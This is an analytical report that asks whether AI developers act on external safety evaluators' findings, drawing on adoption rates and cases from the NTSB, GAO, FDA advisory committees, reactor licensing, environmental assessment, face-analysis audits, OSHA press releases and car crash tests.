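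The four-year rate for 2024 and the five-year rate for 2025 both appear to cover recommendations that GAO made in fiscal 2020. If so, the rate rose from 70% to 77% because agencies implemented almost a quarter of the remaining recommendations in the extra year, and the rise is not evidence that they became more responsive. GAO's reason for using a longer window is plausible, but a longer window raises the rate whatever caused the delays. GAO reported a five-year rate of 78% for fiscal 2026, still short of its 80% target.

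One year changed GAO's figure by seven points, and the time allowed for adoption matters even more for an AI release. Suppose an evaluator asks for three changes, and the developer makes one before launch and the other two over the next six months. Adoption is 33% on launch day and 100% six months later. The launch-day figure is the relevant one for the release decision, because the public was already using the model when the developer made the later changes. An accident investigator can wait several years for an airline to change a procedure, and the NTSB's 82% includes many recommendations that took that long to be adopted.

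According to HSToday's *GAO Releases 2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, agencies have implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations GAO has made since 2010. That figure combines recommendations that are 15 years old with some that are only months old, so it isn't comparable with a rate measured at exactly five years. It therefore doesn't show that agencies take advice on security more seriously than other advice.

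Counting partial compliance can also raise a rate. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that Congress and agencies had "fully or partially addressed" 1,662 of GAO's 2,148 proposals on duplication in government, or 77%. They had fully addressed 1,538 of the 2,148, or 72%.

The next table puts the main rates side by side.

| Body and measure | Rate | Who grades | Time allowed | Date of figure |
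|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, closed in the year | 90% | NTSB board | No fixed limit | 2025 |
| NTSB, all closed since 1967 | 82% | NTSB board | No fixed limit | 2025 |
| GAO, four-year rate | 70% | GAO | Four years | Fiscal 2024 |
| GAO, five-year rate | 78% | GAO | Five years | Fiscal 2026 |
| GAO, cybersecurity since 2010 | 84% | GAO | No fixed limit | End of fiscal 2025 |
| GAO, duplication, fully addressed | 72% | GAO | No fixed limit | March 2026 |

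The Transportation Safety Board of Canada and the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, also grade responses to their own recommendations. The same questions apply to any rate they publish.

An agency's overall rate can also hide its response to the most important advice. In a 2026 letter quoted by NASA Watch, GAO put NASA's overall implementation rate at 72% but said that NASA had implemented no priority recommendations since August 2025. GAO gives that label to unimplemented recommendations that it thinks deserve the attention of an agency's head, for instance because they could save large sums. The State Department implemented six of its 13 priority recommendations in a little over a year, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Rates for priority recommendations should be lower than overall rates, because GAO gives the label only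 to recommendations that an agency has not yet implemented.

The length of such a list is a poor measure of progress. HSToday's *GAO: DHS Faces 39 Priority Recommendations* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had 39 priority recommendations in both May 2025 and July 2026. Between those dates, the department implemented five, and GAO dropped two that were no longer valid and added seven.

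### Why a rate can rise without more influence

Each rate in the table comes from the body that gave the advice. An adviser that wants to look effective has a reason to grade generously, and "Acceptable Alternate Action" leaves the NTSB's board room for judgment. But the board also has a reason to be strict, because approving a fix shortly before the same kind of accident happened again would embarrass it. The 197 open disputes suggest that it is willing to withhold approval. The law requires the NTSB to summarize for Congress why it closed recommendations to federal transport agencies as unacceptable. It would help to have the same explanation for acceptable closures, since generous grading there would raise the rate most.

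Replacing old advice with new can remove refusals from the count. Suppose an agency carries out 80 of 100 recommendations and refuses 20, and the adviser then folds eight of the refused ones into two new recommendations. The eight are superseded and count as neither acceptable nor unacceptable. Once the adviser closes the other 12, the adoption rate is 80 out of 92, or 87%, rather than 80%, and the two replacements start as new requests. An adviser may have good reason to rewrite advice after another accident. The NTSB has separate labels for superseded advice that had drawn acceptable or unacceptable action, so an outsider could restore those cases to the count.

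The mix of requests matters at least as much. A seaplane crash in Washington State killed ten people in 2022, and the NTSB later made three recommendations to the aircraft's manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company changed its maintenance manual so that mechanics replace a small lock ring whenever they take apart the assembly it belongs to, wrote clearer assembly instructions, and sent operators a notice about unapproved seals. The NTSB closed all three recommendations in April 2026. These changes are useful, but none required a new aircraft design, and each counts as much in the statistics as a national regulation that takes years to write.

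An adviser can therefore raise its adoption rate by making easier requests. If recipients carry out 95% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, an adviser that makes 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones will have a rate of 73%. Switching to 80 easy and 20 hard raises the rate to 84%, even though recipients are no more willing to carry out either kind. The UK government tends to accept small changes from parliamentary committees more often than large ones, which suggests that the effect is real.

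The hardest problem is that an implementation rate counts every completed action, including those recipients would have taken anyway. If recipients carry out 90 of 100 recommendations but had already planned 30 of them, the advice changed at most 60 outcomes. Before GAO claims credit for savings or other benefits, its staff must document a cause-and-effect link between GAO's work and the benefit, and show that the agency or Congress has substantially completed the action.

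In one such claim, GAO recorded a saving of about $1 billion on a Navy frigate program. In July 2024 it gave congressional staff a fact sheet on whether the Navy could realistically buy a seventh frigate in fiscal 2025, given long delays to the first six. In March 2025 Congress cut the program's requested funding by the price of one ship. The close match between the advice and the cut is good evidence of influence. But GAO was assessing its own influence, and lawmakers who knew about the delays might have cut the ship without the fact sheet.

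Adoption rates can also understate influence. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, which it describes as improvements that an investigation brought about without a formal recommendation. For example, after a crane's wire rope failed on a cargo ship in 2022, the ship's operator decided to replace such ropes every five years, twice as often as the ship's classification society required. Easy fixes like this aren't counted in the adoption rate, and the recommendations that remain are presumably harder on average. Here too, the investigation may not have caused the change, because the NTSB's definition also allows for actions that began independently of it. A count of formal recommendations would also miss the similar fixes that AI developers make during testing.

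### Which recommendations recipients accept

Researchers have studied the causes of accidents far more than what happens to the recommendations that follow. In an early overview, Sweedler, a former NTSB executive, reviewed nearly 9,000 recommendations from 1967 to 1995 and found that recipients had accepted and implemented over 80%. This matches the NTSB's own figures, as expected, because Sweedler used the NTSB's grades.

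Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, examined in detail the 187 aviation recommendations the NTSB issued from 2015 through 2019. He chose those years because all their investigations had closed, so no more recommendations would follow. He sorted the recommendations by the kind of fix they called for, using categories from a standard model of how people interact with equipment, procedures and their surroundings. He then used software to rate the tone of the letters between the NTSB and the recipients, from very negative to very positive. Some recommendations had two letters and others had several dozen.

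The most common fixes concerned company management, staffing or regulation, ahead of changes to the physical environment. The tone on both sides mostly stayed the same as the correspondence went on, but it differed between recipients and where the NTSB had judged a response unacceptable. This cannot show that harsh letters make refusal more likely, since a refusal would also produce harsh letters. The method is also limited because Roggow did the coding himself without measuring its consistency, and because the software cannot recognize sarcasm or double negatives.

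The letters are in a public NTSB database, so outsiders could also use them to check, with little effort, how far to trust the 82%. They could draw at random 100 closures that the board graded acceptable and judge for themselves whether each recipient did what the NTSB had asked. If they agreed with the board on 90, the share of sound grades among all acceptable closures would probably lie between 83% and 94%.

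Two studies in Roggow's review of earlier research hint at why advice succeeds or fails. Waycaster and colleagues studied safety improvements from 2002 to 2009 and found far more regulatory change in commercial aviation than in other kinds of transport, although aviation was already among the safest. They attributed this partly to investigations of major fatal accidents and the recommendations that followed. If that is right, the severity of an accident may drive adoption as much as the quality of the advice, and an evaluator that tests a model before anything has gone wrong lacks that advantage. Coogan examined two NTSB reports on railway accidents in Chicago, where the transit authority rejected the recommendations, and concluded that the reports had failed to persuade. With only two reports, it is hard to tell whether they were unpersuasive or the transit authority didn't want to change.

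In *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, Paul (2026), a former assistant inspector general at the Department of Energy, found that agencies are more likely to act on advice that fits their existing priorities. Such advice raises the adoption rate, but it is also the most likely to have made no difference. Recommendations that are vague or address several problems at once are hard to close. An AI evaluator that wants a usable record should therefore ask for one change at a time and state what would count as having made it.

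Paul also found that agencies sometimes agree to recommendations they have no plan to carry out. An adoption rate based on recipients' promises will therefore be too high, and a developer that publicly accepts an evaluator's findings may not act on them either. Paul adds that findings often arrive too late for agencies to use, and recommends shorter, faster and interim reports. An agency can often act on a late finding the following year, but an AI developer that receives one after launch has already made its release decision.

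## Comparing with advice given before an approval decision

The NTSB's record is an imperfect guide to AI launches. The board usually advises after an accident has proved that the danger is real, and its advice can still prevent harm years later. An evaluator testing an unreleased model has only test results as evidence and must persuade the developer before the launch.

Advice given shortly before a yes-or-no decision is a closer comparison. Drug approval, reactor licensing and planning permission all have long records of such advice, and the decision-maker in each may reject it.

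### How a drug committee votes

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For a difficult application, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of mostly outside medical and scientific experts, with some members who represent patients, consumers or industry. The FDA chooses whether to call a meeting and what to ask. Members vote yes or no on its questions and then explain their votes. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* reports that some members find it hard to express their views in a yes or no vote. Federal law requires the meetings to be open to the public, with rare exceptions.

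*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 through 2021. At 219 of these meetings, members voted on whether to approve a new drug. They favored approval 149 times, opposed it 66 times and tied four times. The table shows what the FDA then did.

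| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 | Median time from vote to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) | 74 days |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 700 days |

The November 2022 column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. In six cases, the committee first opposed the drug and later supported it, and the FDA approved all six. With those six included, 26 of the 66 drugs with an unfavorable vote (39%) eventually reached the market. Many companies therefore faced a delay of a year or more after a vote against approval, often while new evidence accumulated. The FDA seldom asked the committee to review that evidence before approving the drug.

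An earlier study seems to contradict this one. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 votes on drugs and devices from 2008 through 2015. The FDA's action differed from the advice 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases the FDA was stricter than its advisers. In Daval's figures for November 2022, the FDA was more lenient than its advisers in 20 of 25 disagreements over new drugs.

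Most of the contradiction comes from how much time the FDA had to act before each study's cutoff. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done after one year. In Daval's data at one year, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that the committee supported and approved eight that it opposed, so it was stricter in 73% of disagreements, almost the same as Zhang's figure. Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that 29 of the 48 new products that Zhang's team counted as refused after a favorable vote later won approval.

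Daval and colleagues also describe three votes in which members advised the FDA to wait for the results of a clinical trial. The FDA waited in one case, which concerned a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, but approved the other two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the results came in. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are the closest match here to an evaluator asking a developer to delay a launch until a retest.

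### The approval of aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, after an advisory committee voted nearly unanimously that the trials had not shown that the drug worked. The FDA used its accelerated approval route, which lets it rely on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The measure here was a reduction in amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Because the FDA relied on this measure, it could approve the drug without showing that the committee was wrong about the trials.

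An AI developer can similarly accept an evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous without safeguards, then justify the release by pointing to its safeguards. That argument may be sound, but the evaluator needs a chance to test it.

Approvals against a committee's advice are unusual. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports a study that found only six such approvals in six years. Daval and colleagues cite the aducanumab controversy as an example of how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling its advisers without adequate justification.

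### What agreement can show

Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's decision on a new drug matched the committee's vote 86% of the time after one year. With the same numbers of favorable votes and approvals, chance alone would have produced a match about 55% of the time, so the votes and decisions were related.

Daval and colleagues offer two explanations besides influence. The advisers may accurately predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organize a meeting in a way that favors the decision it wants. The advisers could make such predictions without private knowledge of the FDA's plans, because both sides read the same trial results. Suppose every drug has a right answer, and the committee and the FDA each find it 92.5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 86% of drugs without either influencing the other.

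Zhang and colleagues found more disagreement between the FDA and its committees when the committee was divided, but this is only weak evidence that the advice influenced the FDA. A unanimous committee may be more persuasive, but it may also be unanimous because the evidence is clear, in which case the FDA's own scientists will probably have reached the same view.

The most useful cases are those in which the FDA had taken a position before the committee met. There were three in 2026.

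In 2025, the FDA rejected Capricor's cell therapy as a treatment for the heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Advisers voted nine to three in July 2026 that the company had not provided substantial evidence that the therapy worked, and the FDA refused approval again that November. pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026) presents the second refusal as a result of the vote, but the FDA may have refused without it, since it had already rejected the therapy once.

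The FDA's stated reasons don't show whether the advisers influenced its decision either. Wu (2026) reports in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* that the FDA accused Capricor of changing its statistical plan after the fact and of breaking the rules meant to hide which patients got the real treatment. The advisers had likewise objected to changes in how the main trial measured its results. Capricor stands by its data. The FDA and the committee could have raised similar objections because the FDA listened to the committee or because both noticed the same problem.

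Moderna's flu vaccine is even weaker evidence. Alvarado (2026), in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, notes that the FDA had declined to review it earlier in the year. The FDA had evidently changed its mind before the committee endorsed the vaccine in June, so the vote cannot have caused that reversal.

Replimune's melanoma drug is the best recent sign that advisory committees influence the FDA, because the agency reversed its position after a committee disagreed with it. The FDA had rejected the drug twice when the committee voted 10 to 3 that the trial results were clinically meaningful and possible to evaluate (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). The committee disputed the arguments of the FDA's own scientists, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in August (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*).

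Even so, the FDA had new leaders by then, and BioPharma Dive's *5 FDA decisions to watch in the third quarter of 2026* (2026) was already treating that summer's decisions as a test of how flexible the new leaders would be. They may have wanted to approve the drug and welcomed the committee's vote as grounds for doing so. The vote would still have had some influence, since it made the reversal easier to defend, but much less than if it had changed the leaders' minds.

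### The committees' standing in 2026

The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug center, George Tidmarsh, said he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he said. He later appeared to retreat from this, and he left in November.

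The investment bank Jefferies counted seven FDA advisory committee meetings in 2025, none after July, and found that the FDA went against the committee's advice after three of them. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* compares that 43% with 16% from 2020 through 2024. Seven meetings are too few to establish a change, because at the old rate three or more disagreements in seven would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

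FDA advisory committee meetings resumed on April 30, 2026, after a nine-month gap, when a cancer committee considered two AstraZeneca drugs (*FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, 2026). Several more meetings followed. In September, advisers backed Grail's blood test for many cancers but said it should not replace recommended screening (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*). A study that recorded only a yes or a no would miss that sort of advice.

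Another vote raised doubts about the advice itself. In July an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take for their supposed health benefits. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) described the evidence for their benefits and safety as lacking substance and the vote as a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda. If officials choose advisers who share their views, decisions will match the advice more often, but the advice will be less useful.

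The FDA's advisory committee system still exists formally and, to a lesser extent, in practice. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) reports more than 30 committees, and the FDA has renewed its cancer drug committee until September 2028. But the committees' role remains uncertain, partly because the FDA's leadership is uncertain too. *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, though analysts expected little disruption.

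### The Fermi reactor

In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build the Enrico Fermi reactor in Michigan, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The companies needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both regulated and promoted nuclear power.

In June 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, told it that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC did not publish the advice, and in August it issued a construction permit anyway. Labor unions challenged the permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld it. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of nuclear regulation, covers both the controversy and the court case.

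The AEC's defense was that a construction permit was only the first step. The companies would have to show that the reactor was safe before they could operate it, and they could do the necessary research while they built it. This was reasonable in principle, but once the companies had spent tens of millions of dollars on a plant, it would be much harder to tell them that they could not use it.

In a later letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that a "considerable body of data" had removed its earlier reservations. It recommended the equivalent of a staged AI release. It supported operation at up to one megawatt of heat, compared with 200 at full power, and listed equipment, such as automatic controls, that the plant could do without at that level but would need or benefit from at higher power.

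The committee's doubts may have led to some of the research. But the companies would have needed much of the data anyway, so the later letter shows that they addressed the doubts but not how much the doubts influenced their work. The permit was issued before the doubts were resolved. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, though no one was hurt.

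Congress responded to the dispute in 1957, long before the accident, by writing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into the Atomic Energy Act. The law allowed the committee up to 15 members and required it to review and report on license applications. It also required the reports to be public and the AEC to hold hearings. By November the committee had reported under the amended law on a research reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, in *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957).

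After the reform, the AEC could no longer keep such a report to itself, but it could still overrule the committee's advice. The committee remained advisory for more than 30 years afterward, according to a foreword to the committee's collected reports by the NRC, the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work. The AEC also kept issuing permits before all the evidence was in. One AEC order authorized a reactor based on a finding of "reasonable assurance" that the builder would supply missing technical information. In 1966, a licensing board approved construction of the Indian Point 2 reactor near New York City while noting that the committee had listed several items it still wanted to review.

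The committee's questions now had a formal place in the decision, which probably made them harder to ignore, but these examples don't suggest that the questions often stopped a reactor.

### Environmental impact assessment

An environmental impact assessment predicts the harm that a project such as a road or power station would do, before a public authority decides whether to allow it. The United States introduced these assessments in a 1969 law, and more than 100 countries had adopted them by 2004. The authority normally has to consider the assessment, but it can approve the project even if the assessment predicts severe harm.

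Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, reviewed research on what assessments had changed and found a much larger effect on projects' designs than on decisions to allow them. The clearest figures come from Wood and Jones, who studied 40 decisions in Britain in 1997 by reading the documents and interviewing the people involved. Developers had modified 68% of the projects before or after publishing the assessment. Planning officers believed that the authority would have decided the other way without the assessment in only one case (3%).

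Another 47% of the officers thought the assessment had made no difference at all to the decision. The remaining 50% thought the decision would have been the same but saw other benefits, including information for setting the conditions of approval. These answers are better evidence than agreement rates because Wood and Jones asked directly whether the decision would have been different without the assessment, but the answers are still opinions about something nobody observed.

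Other studies point the same way:

- In a Dutch study of 100 projects, the assessment affected the design of 52%.
- An international survey of assessment specialists and officials found that 72% thought assessments very or moderately influential in setting conditions.
- In a survey of 14 countries and other jurisdictions, six reported no rejections, and in the other eight the rejection rate was between 1% and 20%.

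The design figures probably overstate the assessments' effect, because a count of modified projects includes those that developers changed for other reasons. Ten of the British projects went to a public inquiry. The planning inspectors said none had changed before or during the inquiry because of the assessment's findings, while the developers said one had.

Many changes were also small. An earlier British study found minor changes in 47% of projects and major ones in 11%. Cashmore and colleagues conclude that assessments mostly fine-tune a design and seldom affect fundamental choices such as location. However, in a comparison of 18 assessments in Britain, Germany and Spain, the researchers rated most of the British changes as major, though different people did the rating in each country.

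A modification may not reduce the harm, either. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* found that assessments often describe measures to limit damage as effective without clearly justifying the claim. The same problem arises when an AI developer says it has repaired a safeguard but nobody outside the company has retested it.

Specialists may also exaggerate their own importance. More than half the responses to the international survey came from members of the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA). The foreword to the study behind it, published by the IAIA (1996), gives "a clear yes" to the question of whether assessment had led to better decisions. But only 16% of respondents thought it always prevented damage. Cashmore and colleagues quote the researcher Lars Emmelin, who asked "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?"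 about such favorable conclusions.

These numbers all leave out any projects that companies never propose because they expect a damning assessment. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that this happens but consider it extremely difficult to measure. Rejection rates can therefore be low even if the system stops many bad projects early.

### Changed designs and refused approvals

Two of the three cases show that advice often changes a design but rarely stops an approval.

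| Case | Changes short of refusal | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Drug committees | The FDA followed 14 of 27 votes on safety actions within a year | The FDA held back 58 of 66 new drugs for at least a year after a vote against them |
| Fermi reactor | More research, then a recommendation to start at low power | None; the AEC issued the permit |
| Environmental assessment in Britain | Developers modified 68% of projects | Planning officers thought 3% of decisions would otherwise have gone the other way |

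The drug figures show almost the opposite pattern. The FDA often refuses approval after an unfavorable committee vote, but Zhang and colleagues found that it was slow to adopt the safety measures, such as new warnings, that its committees wanted. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions eventually matched 23 of 26 votes on drug safety.

The columns don't measure quite the same thing. The 58 drugs include every one that the FDA would have held back even without the committee, which may be nearly all of them, whereas the British 3% is an estimate of decisions that the assessment reversed. If someone could ask FDA officials the question that Wood and Jones asked planning officers, the figure for drugs might well be small too.

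The difference also has practical causes. A company cannot easily redesign a drug after its trials, because a different molecule would need new trials. It can narrow the proposed use or collect more data, but collecting data takes years. A builder can move an access road or add a noise barrier and keep the project. AI safeguards are more like the noise barrier, since a developer can change a filter in days without retraining the model. A drug company must also provide substantial evidence that its product works, so a committee that votes no is saying that the application fails a test the FDA must apply. In an environmental assessment, there is usually no level of damage at which the authority must refuse the project.

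For AI, this supports the earlier expectation that advisory evaluations will lead to many more repairs than delays. It also suggests that a finding is more likely to delay a release when it shows that the model fails to meet a standard the developer has already accepted.

In all three cases, though, a public authority makes the final decision. The FDA doesn't lose sales when it turns down a drug. The AEC had a larger stake, because it wanted private companies to build reactors, and it overruled its advisers on one of the most prominent early projects. An AI developer's stake is larger still, since it decides on its own product and loses revenue if it waits. Advice alone will therefore probably stop AI launches at a lower rate than these authorities refused approval.

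Environmental assessment is the closest comparison to an AI developer's position, because the company that wants to build usually changes the design itself. In almost a third of the projects that Wood and Jones studied, all the changes came before the assessment was published. But those companies still needed permission to build, and an early change could help them get it. An AI developer doesn't need permission from AISI or METR, so it has less reason to make expensive changes, though inexpensive fixes may be just as common as in environmental assessment.

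## Checking whether publicity makes advice stick

An advisory evaluator can often publish what it found, even though it cannot refuse a permit. In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, a developer would delay its launch only if the chance of exposure was above 70%. That threshold assumes exposure costs the developer $50 million, but a published finding costs it nothing if nobody acts on it.

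Several groups can make a bad result expensive, under different conditions.

| Who reacts | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Switch to another product | A clear result, a named product and a better alternative |
| Investors | Sell shares or press managers to act | A problem large enough to affect the whole company's value |
| Staff | Demand changes or leave | Bargaining power, such as a union or other job offers |
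| Rivals | Advertise a better score | The same test on several named products |
| Officials | Investigate or write new rules | A finding that bears on a law or a public worry |

When these conditions are missing, publication may have little effect. After the 1957 law made the reactor committee's reports public, the AEC still issued permits before all the evidence was available.

### Face-analysis companies in a public audit

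The best direct evidence from AI concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017, for the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. In December the researchers sent the companies the paper with the company names removed and told them when it would become public. The version published in February 2018 named all three companies.

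In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
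| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

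Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the results show that the two companies were worse in 2018, but not directly that they had improved less. Amazon probably did improve less than the named companies. It misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women in 2018, so if it had improved by 17.7 points, the smallest improvement among the named companies, it would have started at 49%, about the error rate of a coin toss. The same sum for Kairos gives 40%, not much worse than IBM's starting point, so Kairos may have improved just as much as the named companies.

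The researchers also selected the two additional companies non-randomly, choosing Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos is therefore a poor example of a company unaffected by the publicity.

The study also can't separate the effects of publicity and information, because the companies learned about the problem and the coming publication at the same time. IBM released its new version after 66 days. If that count starts from the December notice, as it evidently does, the release came two weeks after *The New York Times* reported the results. IBM must have started work before the article appeared, but it already knew that the results would become public.

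IBM's own figures show why the auditors needed to retest. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the guesses in which its software was at least 99% confident.

### What happened in later audits

Amazon later became a useful test case because the 2019 paper had named it. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai in October 2019 on 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon's gap in gender classification was now 0.5 points and Microsoft's was 0.25. Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points.

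Part of Amazon's apparent improvement could come from the change of photographs. But Clarifai did badly on the same photographs, so they weren't easy for every system. Together with the earlier results, this is fairly good evidence that companies fix a problem faster when an audit names them.

Companies may fix only the publicized problem, however. When the software guessed people's ages, the gap was about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon, compared with 11 at Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors test. An AI developer could block a published jailbreak without blocking similar ones, so a retest should include attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

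The companies made much larger changes in June 2020, more than two years after the first audit and following mass protests over racial equality. IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. Civil rights groups and lawmakers had cited the audits in some of their arguments, but it took a political movement to make the companies stop these sales.

Repeated scoring has had less consistent results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades how much AI developers disclose about their models, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Much of the rise came from a change in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Companies did change their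 behavior, but this shows the effect of asking them for information as much as the effect of ranking them.

The fall is harder to interpret because the 2025 index covered several new companies and, as Stanford HAI cautions, used new criteria. Six companies also scored in 2024 lost between two points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). At least some of this decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

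Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, and those customers may ask more questions before they buy. If so, a public ranking sets a minimum standard, and only demanding customers push companies beyond it.

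### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest causal evidence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in much of the United States. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, but it did not announce these cutoffs.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoffs as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA is more likely to publicize the larger fine. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers of each.

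Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces whose fines were just above the cutoff for a press release than near those just below it. OSHA didn't follow its cutoff rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release itself, which is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% drop from the average of 2.3.

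That figure is quite uncertain. The standard error in Johnson's appendix implies that the true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.4 violations, or about a fifth of the average. The effect also shrinks with distance, to about 0.7 violations among workplaces within 50 kilometers. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), counted only workplaces within five kilometers and estimated 40 or more. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many neighbors one includes.

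Employers seem to have acted because they feared their workers' reaction. In counties with above-average unionization for the sample, a press release led to 1.8 fewer violations, while in the others it had no measurable effect. Press releases also had larger effects where the main local newspaper was small, and small newspapers were more likely to cover them. Violations not mentioned in the press release fell about as much as those that were, which suggests that employers weren't just learning which rules OSHA was enforcing.

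The evidence that the publicized workplaces themselves improved is weaker. Their violations fell by 1.4 per inspection, but when Johnson excluded inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the drop was 0.6 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

OSHA can impose fines, unlike an AI evaluator. Workplaces on both sides of the cutoff had received similar fines, so the fines don't explain Johnson's result. But a news story about breaking the law is probably more damaging than one about ignoring advice. The study is still a reason to check whether a report on one AI developer changes what its rivals do. Skilled AI researchers can find other jobs easily, which may give them some of the leverage that unions gave workers in Johnson's study, as long as the researchers care about the evaluator's finding.

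### Two cars with bad test results

Euro NCAP, a European program that crash-tests new cars, aimed to act sooner than the law. New legal crash tests wouldn't apply to every new car until October 2003, according to The AA, a British motoring organization. In 1997 Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100, a small British car, one star out of four. The car magazine evo reports that several rivals got two stars, the Ford Fiesta and VW Polo got three, and the Rover's sales collapsed. Rover withdrew the car about six months after the results came out.

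Buyers could easily react to the result because they had a simple score, a named car and better cars of the same size. But Rover had launched the car in 1990, as the Metro, and never directly replaced it after production ended in December 1997, according to Honest John, a motoring website. LRO's *Did you know how the Rover 100 was killed off?*, a weak source, reports that sales were already falling behind those of competitors. The crash test probably brought forward the end of a car that had few years left. Euro NCAP (1997) noted that a little improvement would have earned the car a second star, but Rover evidently decided that such an old model wasn't worth improving.

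In May 2018 the product-testing organization Consumer Reports declined to recommend Tesla's new Model 3, partly because it took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, which Fortune (2018) noted was seven feet more than a full-sized Ford pickup. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, immediately promised a fix on Twitter. The repair was inexpensive, and Tesla sent it to its cars as a software update that weekend. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 braking* (2018) records that the organization recommended the car by May 30, nine days after Musk's promise.

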